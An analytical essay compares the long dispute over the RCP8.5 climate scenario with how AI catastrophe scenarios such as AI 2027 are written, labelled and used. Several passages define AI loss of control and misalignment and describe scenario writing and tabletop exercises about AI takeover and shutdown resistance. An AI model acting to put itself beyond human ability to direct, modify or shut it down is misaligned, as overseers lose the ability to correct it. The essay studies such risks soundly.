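# Disputes over worst-case climate scenarios and their lessons for AI catastrophe scenarios

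## Scenarios, forecasts and baselines in climate and AI research

Climate scientists and AI researchers both write scenarios, which are coherent descriptions of how the future could unfold under stated assumptions, with no claim that it will. Some of them describe disasters. The most disputed in climate research is RCP8.5, the highest of four standard greenhouse-gas pathways that modellers published in 2011. Many researchers used it to estimate the harm warming could do. For years scientists, and later politicians, argued over whether it showed where the world was heading, a remote danger, or a future that could no longer happen. A well-known example from AI research is *AI 2027*, a story that the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published in April 2025. In it, AI systems surpass humans at every task over a single year.

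People who write AI catastrophe scenarios could make two opposite mistakes that climate researchers have accused one another of making in the dispute over RCP8.5. One is presenting an extreme case as the expected one, and the other is dropping it because it is unlikely. Much of the dispute was about labels, because people read the same curve as a warning, a baseline for comparison or a forecast depending on its caption.

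### What an author claims with each label

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments, has long tried to standardize terms such as "projection" and "forecast". The IPCC's *Definitions and Role of Scenarios* defines a projection as any description of the future and the path leading to it, though climate researchers mostly use the word for estimates from climate models. A projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely", even if none of its numbers change. Not everyone followed the official usage, and the IPCC (2007) observed that some studies used "scenario" for what was really a best guess.

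A climate projection contains a conditional forecast, one that holds only if a stated condition is met. The IPCC's 2013 report gave a best estimate for RCP8.5 of 4.3C of warming by the last two decades of the century, with a "likely" range of 3.2C to 5.4C, according to *Factcheck*, a Carbon Brief article by McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026). "Likely" here describes how strongly the climate would respond to the emissions in RCP8.5, not how probable those emissions are. AI forecasters also make conditional forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected AI that could replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Repeating either estimate without its condition turns it into a much stronger claim.

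A baseline scenario assumes either no new policy or no policy at all against the problem under study, and this ambiguity has caused trouble. The IPCC's *Glossary* (2014) defined a baseline as a counterfactual future without climate policies beyond those already in force, legislated or planned, but also gave "no policy scenario" as another name for it. The two meanings were nearly equivalent when few countries had climate policies, but they diverge further with each new law. "Business as usual" is a looser term, which readers often take to mean the most likely future. The *Glossary* noted that the term had fallen out of favour because business as usual over a whole century is "hard to fathom".

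A worst-case scenario is among the worst futures that its authors consider possible or plausible, and they need to state which. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) call a future plausible if it has a non-negligible likelihood, and admit that this is a subjective judgement. A physically possible future can therefore be implausible under their definition.

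Suppose an author writes, "By 2090 the sea covers the harbour district." If this is a scenario, critics can challenge its assumptions or logic, but a dry district in 2090 would not refute it. If it is a projection, it follows from a sea-level model and an assumed path of emissions, and it fails only if emissions follow that path and the district stays dry. If it is a forecast, the author expects the flood, and a dry district counts against the author. If it is a baseline, it shows what happens if the city builds no sea wall, so that engineers can work out the value of building one. It has served that purpose even if the city then builds the wall and stays dry. If it is a worst case, it marks roughly how bad things could get, and a mayor would misread it by telling residents that the flood is coming or by ignoring it because it is improbable.

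### How climate researchers produce a scenario

A finding such as "this region could lose a third of its harvest under high emissions" comes from a long series of steps, with different specialists working on almost every one.

1. Socioeconomic storyline. Researchers describe in words how population, economic growth, technology and politics might develop. The five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), in use since 2017, range from a cooperative, low-consumption world to one of rapid growth on fossil fuels.
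2. Integrated assessment model. This computer model joins the economy, the energy system and land use. Modellers enter the storyline's figures for population and income, and calculate how much coal, solar power or farmland such a world would use.
3. Emissions. The model run yields yearly amounts of carbon dioxide and other gases. The teams adjust them so that every scenario starts from the same historical record.
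4. Radiative forcing. The gases change the Earth's energy balance, and scientists measure that change in watts per square metre. The 8.5 in RCP8.5 is the forcing in 2100. Some readers take it for a temperature.
5. Climate model. Modelling centres simulate the resulting temperature, rainfall and humidity. Their models differ, so the answer is a range.
6. Impact study. Other researchers refine the coarse output to a local scale, correct its known biases and estimate the effect on crops, rivers or cities.

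Researchers have not always developed the parts of a climate scenario in the same order. According to MIT's *Climate Scenarios*, a guide for general readers, the RCPs gave only future levels of greenhouse gases, and the shared storylines came years later. In past rounds, climate modellers also took the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air as given. Van Vuuren and colleagues now ask for most runs to start from emissions, so that each model's carbon cycle determines how much of the gas stays in the air. They expect this to widen the range of results.

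The process is slow and expensive. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that in the previous round, the work from the integrated assessment models to the final climate runs lasted from 2015 to 2020, by which time the first five years covered by the scenarios had already passed. Impact researchers could start only after that. Computing costs also limit the centres to a handful of scenarios, so all users have to rely on the same few.

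The designers assume that climate change does no damage to the societies in their storylines, and leave impact researchers to estimate the damage. This assumption matters most in the hottest scenarios, which combine severe warming with an economy that grows as though the heat did it no harm. Van Vuuren and colleagues state openly that their judgements of plausibility depend on it. Someone who reads only the impact study, produced five stages later, is unlikely to know about the assumption.

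### Who designs, who runs and who assesses

The teams that build integrated assessment models produce the emission figures. ScenarioMIP, a research group with members from several branches of climate science, designs the common set of scenarios and chooses which team's version of each to use. For the newest set, it met in Reading in June 2023, sent a draft to about 80 reviewers, opened a later draft to public comment and published the design in April 2026. ScenarioMIP is part of the World Climate Research Programme's Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which asks dozens of modelling centres worldwide to run the same experiments so that their results can be compared.

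In a statement of 20 May 2026, the IPCC explained that it runs no models, conducts no research of its own and owns none of the scenarios in its reports. Its authors assess the published literature, about 50,000 papers and studies a year. Detlef van Vuuren told Carbon Brief that ScenarioMIP had treated the IPCC's input like any other review comment.

The IPCC did not write the current scenarios, but it is closely connected to the work behind them. CMIP times its rounds to fit the IPCC's reports, and ScenarioMIP's climate runs were central to the IPCC's latest assessment of the physical science. Critics who now accuse the IPCC of inventing or withdrawing a scenario have the wrong organisation, but the mistake is understandable, because most people meet the scenarios in IPCC reports and the IPCC did publish its own set in 2000.

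### How AI researchers produce a catastrophe scenario

Four terms recur in AI scenarios. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all such tasks. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them.

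Definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the outcome must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets a higher bar, requiring that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A single model that people can't reliably shut down, running in one data centre, might meet the European definition but fall far short of the other. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that misalignment, the cause people usually suspect, is only one of several ways in which people could lose control. The experts who contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* disagree widely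 about how likely loss of control is, and estimates of that likelihood are comparable only if they concern the same event.

A small team usually writes an AI scenario as a story. Four people wrote the content of *AI 2027*, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. The team wrote about one period, asked what would follow from it, wrote the next, and continued until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and repeated the process. They later added a more hopeful ending that branches off from roughly the same premises. The text drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In such an exercise, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing out the development of AGI.

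Alongside the story, the team keeps a timelines model, a set of equations for estimating when AI will reach certain milestones. The version in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has three stages. The first starts from measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. The team extends that trend to the point where AI could replace all the programmers on an AI project, allowing for limits on computing power and for the help that AI already gives its own developers. The second stage covers "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, and runs until AI needs no human researchers. In the third, AI improves itself, and the team simulates whether and how fast it reaches superintelligence. The team runs the model many times with different settings and adjusts the resulting dates by judgement.

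Only some of the model's settings come from data; the team describes the rest as intuitive guesses, which can change the forecast considerably. METR, the research organisation whose measurements the model starts from, criticised it in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR argues that one setting, which controls whether each doubling of task length is easier than the last, could by itself move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. This 21-year difference is a good reason to treat the model's dates with caution, although it does not show that they are too early.

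CFG, a European think tank, developed multiple scenarios rather than a single story. It started with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether a binding international treaty exists. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, the team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into families. The approach was partly inspired by the climate SSPs, and the team describes its scenarios as not predictive.

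Far fewer people produce AI scenarios than climate scenarios. At the AI Futures Project, one group wrote the story, built the model and recruited the reviewers. A small group can revise its work in months, while climate researchers need years. But no separate body chooses which AI scenarios everyone should use, and no other teams run the same assumptions through dozens of rival models.

### Four uses of an extreme scenario

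People put extreme scenarios to at least four uses, and an objection that is fatal to one use may hardly touch another.

A stress test checks whether a policy, a building or an institution would hold up if things went badly. Engineers do this when they design a sea wall for more sea-level rise than they expect. The scenario has to be possible and bad enough to expose weaknesses, but it does not have to be likely. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes an example from the team's own work. While writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, the team noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance did not yet exist. They revised an earlier chapter to include an emergency programme to develop it, and changed their policy priorities to match. That a scenario is unlikely is therefore a weak objection to a stress test.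 A stronger objection is that the planner tested against only one bad future, which the team itself names as perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario.

A scientific experiment needs less realism. Climate modellers want to know how the effect of greenhouse gases emerges from the climate's natural swings, and a large increase in those gases makes the effect easier to see, whether or not such an increase is likely. The closest equivalent in AI scenario work is probably the tabletop exercise. The AI Futures Project has run its exercise more than 30 times from the same starting point, in which an American company has built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. The results differ each time, ranging from a company taking power while governments look on to, in a few cases, world war. These results are evidence of how people reason in those roles, but rather weak evidence of what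 AI systems would do.

A forecast is meant to describe what is likely to happen. *AI 2027* gives its goal as "predictive accuracy", which makes it a forecast. It contains many claims that events could prove wrong, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later scored those about 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Grading RCP8.5 that way would make little sense, because its designers never offered it as a best guess.

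The last use of scenarios is persuasion. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander hoped the scenario would make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible", or at least get critics to talk specifics. This is honest if readers end up believing what the evidence supports, but a vivid story can lead them to believe more than that. The AI Futures Project warns of the simulation heuristic, the tendency to rate an event as more likely because it is easy to picture, and a detailed month-by-month narrative is very easy to picture. It is fair to judge a persuasive scenario by whether readers come away with a sound idea of how likely it is.

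People sometimes use the same scenario for different purposes, even within a few lines. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, called *AI 2027* a hypothetical narrative when introducing a podcast about it, then recommended its bold predictions in the next sentence. In climate research, limited computing budgets make the problem worse because physicists, flood planners and governments have to share the same few model runs. Van Vuuren told Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 was always meant as a "low-probability, high-risk scenario", but some of the researchers who used it called it business as usual.

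## How a high-emission pathway came to be called business as usual

Keywan Riahi and his colleagues at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute in Austria, built RCP8.5 and were among the first to call it business as usual. They used the phrase twice in the 2011 paper that documents the pathway. They meant that it was one of many possible futures without climate policy, and one with unusually high emissions. Other researchers took the phrase to mean the future to expect if governments did nothing, and a few were still defending it ten years later.

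### What the builders assumed

The four RCPs began as a stopgap. Climate modellers needed new scenarios by 2010 for the IPCC's next report, but the energy modellers could not finish a full set of socioeconomic storylines by then. According to *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, an explainer for Carbon Brief by Hausfather (2019), the modellers instead fixed four levels of radiative forcing, far enough apart for the results to differ clearly, and chose one scenario to represent each.

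For the highest level, Riahi, Rao and colleagues updated their 2007 scenario in *RCP 8.5* (2011). In it, the world's population reaches 12 billion by 2100. Income per person grows slowly, to about $20,000 in 2005 dollars, well below the median of the scenario literature. Poor countries hardly catch up with rich ones. Countries aim for self-sufficiency, trade little energy or technology, and burn the fuels they have at home. The cost of renewable energy falls by less than 10% each time capacity doubles, so fossil fuels remain cheaper.

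Assuming slow technical progress greatly increases projected energy demand. The team assumed that the energy needed per dollar of output would fall by 0.5% a year, although it had fallen by about 1% a year between 1940 and 2000. After a century, energy use per dollar would be 61% of its starting value at the slower rate and 37% at the faster rate, so an economy of the same size would use about two-thirds more energy at the slower rate. In RCP8.5, total energy demand almost triples.

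Fossil fuels supply most of the energy in Riahi and colleagues' scenario. Coal use rises almost tenfold by 2100, partly because people turn coal into liquid fuel as conventional oil runs short. Later writers usually give a fivefold or sixfold rise, probably because they count from a later year, when coal use was already higher. The scenario's greenhouse-gas emissions triple, to the equivalent of about 120 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

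"Business as usual" in this paper meant a world that controlled air pollution but not carbon dioxide. The team assumed that governments would fully enforce existing and planned air pollution laws, and pass stricter ones as people grew richer. In the scenario, sulphur emissions therefore fall steeply even though coal use rises sharply.

Hausfather reports that the forcing in RCP8.5 was at around the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available, and around the 98th percentile of all published scenarios. About 40 other scenarios reached a similar level. These percentiles don't translate into a 10% or 2% chance, because modellers publish the scenarios that interest them, not a random sample of possible futures. Whether anyone can assign a probability to such a pathway at all became a separate dispute.

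### Why it did not look absurd in 2011

Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) point out in *On the death of RCP8.5* that global emissions had risen by 30% in the decade before the 2011 RCP8.5 paper came out. Clean energy was expensive then, and electric cars hardly existed. Emissions had been growing by about 2.7% a year, but they need to grow by only about 1.1% a year to triple over a century, as they do in RCP8.5. Someone writing in 2011 could therefore see RCP8.5 as a marked slowdown from recent growth. The demanding assumption was that emissions would keep growing until 2100, with no lasting turn away from coal.

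Riahi and colleagues called the pathway "a relatively conservative business as usual case" in one place and a high-emission pathway in another. Both times they were comparing it with the rest of the scenario literature, and readers who knew that literature would have understood that most no-policy scenarios had lower emissions. Riahi later told Carbon Brief he wished he had been "clearer with what I meant by business as usual".

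### How the label spread

RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways modelled without any climate policy. The RCP6.0 run included some, but a world with no climate policy could also reach that level of forcing, and the 2011 overview of the pathways described RCP6.0 as either a medium baseline or a high mitigation case. A researcher who wanted a no-policy future and had only the four labels to go by would naturally pick RCP8.5.

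Richard Moss and colleagues, who set out the plan for the new scenarios in *Nature* in 2010, warned against using RCP8.5 as the no-policy reference for the other three. The four pathways rested on different assumptions about society and technology, so subtracting the damage in RCP4.5 from the damage in RCP8.5 does not isolate the benefit of climate policy. Riahi and colleagues made the comparison properly by keeping their own storyline and tightening the limit on emissions until forcing fell to the level of each of the other pathways. Reaching 6.0 watts per square metre meant avoiding about 40% of the century's carbon dioxide emissions, reaching 4.5 watts meant avoiding 60%, and reaching 2.6 watts meant avoiding 87%.

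Few impact researchers had such matched runs for their own questions, but they had plenty of data for RCP8.5. RCP4.5 and RCP8.5 were the only pathways that participating centres had to run for CMIP5, the round of climate modelling that fed the IPCC's 2013 report, according to *Greater Greenland Ice Sheet contribution to global sea level rise in CMIP6*. Most studies of climate impacts compare a high scenario with a low one, and effects show up more clearly when the gap is wider, as the University of Hamburg's *RCP-8.5* explains. The storylines that should have given researchers a better choice of no-policy futures came out in 2017, about five years late.

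By then the phrase was in common use. Hausfather found RCP8.5 described as the business-as-usual outcome in "hundreds of different papers". For example, *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, a paper on coral-reef experiments, lists RCP2.6 as ambitious mitigation, RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 as moderate reductions, and RCP8.5 as "a 'business-as-usual' scenario" without future efforts to reduce emissions. Each description is defensible, but together they lead the reader to think that a world without such efforts ends up at RCP8.5.

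Government assessments could imply that a high-emission pathway was business as usual without using the phrase. *Reassessing the RCPs* (2019), a critical post on the climatologist Judith Curry's blog, quotes the US Fourth National Climate Assessment as associating RCP8.5 with "continued high emissions growth" and presenting the other pathways as different ways of cutting emissions. The assessment also stated prominently that current emissions were tracking RCP8.5.

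Another example is Risky Business, a project that aimed to make the climate threat feel "real, immediate and potentially devastating" to companies. The investors Tom Steyer and Henry Paulson and the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg each put $500,000 into it. According to Heins's *Climate Cooking*, which reposts criticism by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. and others, the project's report called RCP8.5 "the closest to a business-as-usual trajectory" and based its economic analysis on it. The report also treated policy as a way of moving from one RCP to another, although Moss and colleagues had warned against comparing RCPs this way.

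RCP8.5 also reached newspaper readers. Before the 2015 Paris climate conference, a surge of studies and articles warned of a dismal future without strong policy. *A closer look at scenario RCP8.5* (Kummer, 2015) traced these warnings to that scenario.

Nobody knows exactly how many studies mislabelled the pathway. Pielke (2025), in *The Apocalypse Machine Rolls On*, reports that Google Scholar returns more than 49,000 papers that have used RCP8.5. This figure shows how dominant the scenario was, but it is a poor measure of misuse because it includes papers by physicists who needed a strong forcing and papers that clearly called the scenario a high-end case.

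### The objections and the replies

In December 2015 Kummer, working only from the published documents, objected that RCP8.5 was a useful worst case but not business as usual. The academic challenge began with coal. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal to burn as much as RCP8.5 required. They also compared the newer no-policy scenarios with history. *The battle for climate science and policy*, an essay from the conservative American think tank AEI, cites their finding that coal use per person rises sixfold by 2100 in the storyline behind SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, although it has been flat over the long term.

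This was serious evidence because it did not depend on any climate policy adopted after 2011. If there was never enough coal available at a reasonable cost, the pathway was already doubtful when it was published. Riahi and colleagues had acknowledged that the pathway's fossil-fuel use went well beyond the reserves that companies could then extract. But estimates of reserves grow as prices rise and mining improves, so the argument made RCP8.5 much less believable without ruling it out.

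Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters, a research director at the Norwegian climate institute CICERO, brought the matter to a far larger audience with a comment in *Nature* in January 2020. According to a 2021 summary of the exchange by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, a Canadian research centre, they argued that coal use seemed to have peaked and that current policies pointed to about 3C of warming by 2100, compared with about 5C under RCP8.5. They said that calling the worst case business as usual could make people defeatist and make climate action look more expensive than it was. They also blamed the scenario designers' habit of giving no likelihoods, since users without guidance make up their own.

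Some of their critics agreed with them about the label. Hausfather and Peters had written that RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible every year, which suggests that it had once been plausible and that the world had since made progress. The AEI essay objects that this was a slanted account of Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's work, which had found fault with the scenario itself. The disagreement affects how much credit climate policy deserves. In 2026 Hausfather and colleagues conceded that a tripling of emissions may never have been very plausible, though they maintained that a doubling was. They estimate that policy and cheaper technology have lowered expected warming in 2100 by about 0.7C compared with the average no-policy scenario. The reduction would be 1.7C if measured from RCP8.5, so the wrong baseline can also more than double governments' apparent success.

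The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt thought the fuss over the term "business as usual" was exaggerated. His *BAU wow wow* (2020) proposed a four-star scale for scientific critiques, from one star if papers needed a sentence or two edited to four if everyone had to rewrite their papers from scratch. If scientists would only stop using the term, as the IPCC had already suggested, that was fine with him but "not very substantive". He is right about papers on how clouds respond to greenhouse gases. But if a study presents the difference between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 as the benefit of climate policy, changing a sentence won't fix the calculation. For such studies, the critique would deserve at least two stars on his scale, because whole sections would need reframing, and some studies would need new model runs.

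### Did emissions follow RCP8.5?

Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 more directly later in 2020, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They added up human carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 and found that RCP8.5 matched the total to within 1%. They then extended the comparison with two projections based on work by the International Energy Agency, one for government policies in force and one for those announced. For 2030, RCP8.5 was the closest of the four pathways to both projections. For 2050, the projections fell between RCP4.5 and RCP8.5, and the team recommended RCP8.5 as a precaution because the projections left out carbon that warming might release. Woodwell Climate Research Center's *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk* quotes their conclusion that "if RCP8.5 did not exist, we'd have to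 create it".

The match up to 2020 is weaker evidence than it sounds. A year earlier, Peters had told Carbon Brief that all scenarios look on track in the early years because modellers start them from the same base year. An early match therefore does little to show which scenario the world is following.

Hausfather and Peters replied that the result for 2030 and 2050 depended on very uncertain emissions from changes in land use, such as clearing forests. Schwalm's team assumed that these emissions would rise, whereas they fall in the RCPs. With other estimates, current and announced policies were closer to RCP4.5 and RCP6.0. Schwalm's team answered that carbon dioxide has the same effect on the atmosphere whatever its source, that RCP8.5 was also the closest match to the measured atmospheric concentration, and that land-use emissions had repeatedly failed to peak when projected.

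Schwalm's team have a fair point that the total is what matters for describing how much carbon dioxide has accumulated. But the extreme warming in RCP8.5 comes late in the century and depends heavily on coal. If the world matches RCP8.5's total in 2030 by clearing more forest and burning less coal than the pathway assumes, that is no particular reason to expect a coal boom in 2070.

Schwalm's defence of RCP8.5 is also strongest over the period when the choice of pathway matters least. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium notes that the pathways do not lead to significantly different global climates until near the middle of the century, so the projected impacts over the next two decades are similar under all of them. A city planning for 2040 can therefore use RCP8.5 without much harm, but the pathway's match with emissions so far does not justify presenting its results for 2090 as the expected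 outcome.

### From a wrong label to a charge of misconduct

In 2021 the dispute turned to the conduct of scientists. *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Pielke and Ritchie 2021) called the continuing misuse of scenarios "one of the most significant failures of scientific integrity" of the century. It compared the field to breast cancer research in 2007, where erroneous studies remained in the literature and kept misinforming scientists. Pielke later described a companion paper on the "misuse and abuse" of scenarios as their magnum opus.

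Their opponents conceded little. In *Climate Scenarios and Reality*, a reply published in Issues in Science and Technology, critics called the pair "wildly off base". Chris Field, who had co-chaired the IPCC's work on climate impacts, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, defended the label. They wrote that RCP8.5 had long been described as a business-as-usual pathway with no climate policies in place, and that this "remains 100% accurate". The passage appears in Heins's repost of Pielke's essay *How Groupthink, Misinformation, And Lack Of Self-Correction Undermined Climate Science*.

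Field and McNutt are right if business as usual means any future without climate policy. But dozens of scenarios with much lower emissions also fit that definition, and readers who see the term applied to only one scenario will assume it is typical.

Pielke and Ritchie's comparison with cancer research goes too far. A climate model run with RCP8.5 still gives a valid estimate of what would happen under that forcing, whatever the scenario is called. They have a stronger case for calling the misuse pervasive, since it reached a national assessment and a well-funded campaign as well as hundreds of papers.

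The IPCC rejected the label in 2022. Its report on reducing emissions still accepted scenarios like RCP8.5 for studying high-end risks, but said they do not show an ordinary business-as-usual future and "should therefore not be presented as such". Riahi, who had put the phrase into the founding paper eleven years earlier, was the first-named author of the chapter, and Peters and Van Vuuren were among his co-authors. Modellers replaced the scenario itself, and politicians joined the dispute, well after the 2022 report.

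### Which uses the defences justify

The IPCC still allowed for high-forcing runs in the 2022 statement, and people who wanted to keep RCP8.5 had good arguments that did not depend on the scenario being likely.

The best reason to use an extreme scenario is that its strong signal makes it useful for studying the physics. It also brings out the differences between climate models. For the IPCC's 2013 report, only 12 models with a working carbon cycle took part in a set of runs starting from emissions, and because computing time was limited, they used only the emissions of RCP8.5. Carbon Brief's *How carbon cycle feedbacks could make global warming worse* explains that this made it easy to see where the models disagreed. If a region's response to warming is roughly proportional, a researcher can also use a high-forcing run to estimate the response per degree and apply it to a cooler future.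 But the researcher can't report the heatwaves in that run as those the region should expect in 2090.

A second defence is that warming could release carbon from soils, wetlands and thawing permafrost, so moderate human emissions might still produce RCP8.5's level of forcing. The Center for Progressive Reform's *RCP 8.5 Is Fine, Actually* makes this case at length. It wrongly states that the RCPs model only fossil-fuel emissions, when Riahi and colleagues also counted methane from livestock and nitrous oxide from fertiliser. But the models do represent natural emissions poorly.

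The known feedbacks make every pathway hotter, but on the estimates below they are far too small to turn a moderate one into RCP8.5, which is a problem for this argument. When researchers ran climate models from the emissions behind RCP8.5 and let the carbon cycle respond, the average forcing was about 8.75 watts per square metre. That is 0.25 above the pathway's nominal 8.5, a tenth of the gap between RCP6.0 and RCP8.5. None of the models in the 2013 round included thawing permafrost, which would add to the forcing. *The impact of the permafrost carbon feedback on global climate* puts the extra warming from permafrost by 2100 at 0.29C under RCP8.5, give or take 0.21C, but at only 0.05C to 0.15C under RCP4.5.

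Moderate emissions could still cause high warming if the climate is more sensitive than scientists expect. Hausfather and colleagues describe 841 runs of a simple climate model for the new medium scenario, which follows current policies. Sensitivity and feedbacks both varied from run to run. Median warming in 2100 was 2.8C, but about 2% of the runs reached at least 4C, which is close to the IPCC's best estimate for RCP8.5. That is a good reason to plan for high warming even if emissions stay moderate. The best way to study this possibility is to run a high-sensitivity model with moderate emissions. An analyst who instead raises emissions to stand in for feedbacks, and then applies the full range of model responses, risks counting some of the same warming twice.

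The third defence of RCP8.5 is that it can serve as a stress test. The Center for Progressive Reform points out that global models divide the Earth into coarse blocks and can miss some of the processes that produce extreme heat or rain in one place. A town might therefore see extremes under moderate global warming that appear in the models only under RCP8.5. Engineers can use those conditions to find the weak points of a planned bridge, but to decide how much strengthening is worth the money, they also need to know how likely the conditions are. Emergency planners, who prepare for rare disasters, have more use for such a scenario than a ministry drawing up its ordinary budget.

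None of these arguments supports using RCP8.5 alone to measure what climate policy achieves or what inaction would cost. Those estimates need a range of no-policy futures, and the two camps were closer on this than their language suggests. Hausfather recommended baselines with forcing between 6.0 and 8.5 watts per square metre. Pielke, in *How Could the IPCC Make an Error this Large?*, wrote that the developers of the RCPs had advised a range from 4.5 to 8.5, and that researchers "bet the farm" on the top end.

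### How the conditions dropped out

Hausfather attributes the misuse of RCP8.5 to a breakdown in communication between energy modellers and climate modellers, while Pielke and Ritchie see a failure of integrity. Poor communication is enough to explain the first few years. The founding paper used the phrase "business as usual", only one pathway lacked climate policy, the modelling centres had to run it, and the alternatives were late. This explanation is less convincing after 2017, when the objections had been published. *How different are RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 climate change impacts?* similarly concludes that science corrected itself but took too long. Some of the delay was probably inertia, since researchers also kept using RCP8.5 to compare new results with old ones.

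The conditions disappeared gradually, and most of the omissions were reasonable. Riahi's team took 25 pages to describe the scenario's population, coal, farming and technology. A climate modeller needed only the resulting gases and land use, because the physics of warming is the same whether 8 billion or 12 billion people caused it. A coral biologist needed sea temperatures from the climate model and a few words to tell her readers where they came from. "Business as usual" was short, familiar and already in the literature. A journalist reporting her results could keep the phrase and leave out the technical name.

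Hardly anyone along the way could have noticed the loss. Peters told Carbon Brief in 2019 that only "a vanishingly small number of modellers" in either field understood why the scenarios had been developed as they were. The "8.5" in the official name gives the forcing in 2100 but not how the world gets there. To check whether the biologist's scenario was really business as usual, a reader had to follow the references back through the climate model to a paper on energy systems, which described 12 billion people burning almost ten times as much coal.

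## The replacement of RCP8.5 in 2026 and the political reaction

In April 2026 ScenarioMIP published the design of seven scenarios for CMIP7, the new round of climate modelling, none with emissions as high as those in RCP8.5. Van Vuuren and colleagues explained in a single sentence that such emissions "have become implausible", citing the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. Less than six weeks later, President Donald Trump said the United Nations had admitted its projections were wrong. Several climate scientists took the same change as evidence that climate policy was working. Van Vuuren and colleagues did not measure how much each of the three causes had contributed, so their paper doesn't establish either claim.

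### The seven scenarios

ScenarioMIP released the emissions data on 1 September. The same day, Hausfather (2026) published results in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* from running each scenario 841 times through a simple climate model, varying how strongly the climate responds. The table gives his median estimate of warming in 2100 compared with 1850–1900, and each scenario's net carbon dioxide emissions from 2024 to 2100 in billions of tonnes.

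| Scenario | Main assumption | CO2, 2024–2100 | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 3,820 | 3.3C |
| High-to-Low | Close to High until mid-century, then a rapid fall to net-zero CO2 by 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8C |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9C |
| Medium-to-Low | Same as Medium until 2040, then a gradual fall to net-zero CO2 by 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3C |
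| Low | Warming likely stays below 2C | 673 | 1.8C |
| Low-to-Negative | Warming overshoots 1.5C, then large-scale carbon removal brings it down | 384 | 1.7C |
| Very Low | Warming returns to about 1.5C with as little overshoot as plausible | 310 | 1.6C |

In the same model, SSP5-8.5 leads to 4.7C. High has half the carbon dioxide emissions of SSP5-8.5 but well over half the warming, partly because the world had already warmed by about 1.1C in the 2010s. Hausfather also ran the top scenario from each of the three previous generations, the oldest of which dates from 2000. All three reached between 4.6C and 4.9C, so the designers have lowered the warming in the top scenario for the first time in about 25 years. But one in twenty runs of High still exceeded 4.4C, not far below the median for SSP5-8.5.

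The bottom of the range has moved up. SSP1-1.9, the lowest scenario in the previous set, had emissions falling rapidly from 2020, which did not happen. Very Low emits almost three times as much as SSP1-1.9 from 2024 onwards and has about a 90% chance of passing 1.5C. It also requires removing 655 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air by 2150. Low-to-Negative requires removing 2,360 billion tonnes, equal to about 60 years of today's emissions. It stores about 1,750 billion tonnes of that underground, more than the 1,460 billion that Matthew Gidden and colleagues considered prudent in 2025, though within their range of uncertainty. Many of the engineered removal methods are still at an early stage. The carbon removal in this scenario deserves as much scrutiny as critics gave the coal use in RCP8.5.

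### What the designers changed

The old names combined a storyline with a forcing level, so readers had to know what both halves of "SSP5-8.5" stood for. The new names describe only the path of emissions. "High" doesn't indicate that the scenario requires governments to abandon their climate policies. "Medium" is more likely to mislead, because it sounds like the middle of the likely range.

The team also dropped the no-policy baseline. All seven scenarios start from the policies of 2025 and differ in whether governments keep, strengthen or abandon them. This removes the old ambiguity in the word "baseline", but researchers cannot use the set to work out what existing policies have already achieved, because that requires a comparison with a world in which the policies never existed. Van Vuuren and colleagues encourage others to build such counterfactual scenarios.

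The High scenario has emissions as high as its designers find plausible under a policy rollback. In its storyline, nationalism revives, countries put up trade barriers and focus on their own security, and domestic and international climate policy collapses. The designers suggest that local opposition to wind farms, or a shortage of minerals for solar panels and batteries, could contribute. They found that a fast-growing world running on fossil fuels would emit about as much, but chose the fragmented world because its people would find it harder to adapt to climate change. Van Vuuren and colleagues rule out the uses that caused most of the trouble with RCP8.5, writing that High is "not a 'business-as-usual' scenario" and that the other scenarios should not be measured against it as a no-policy reference.

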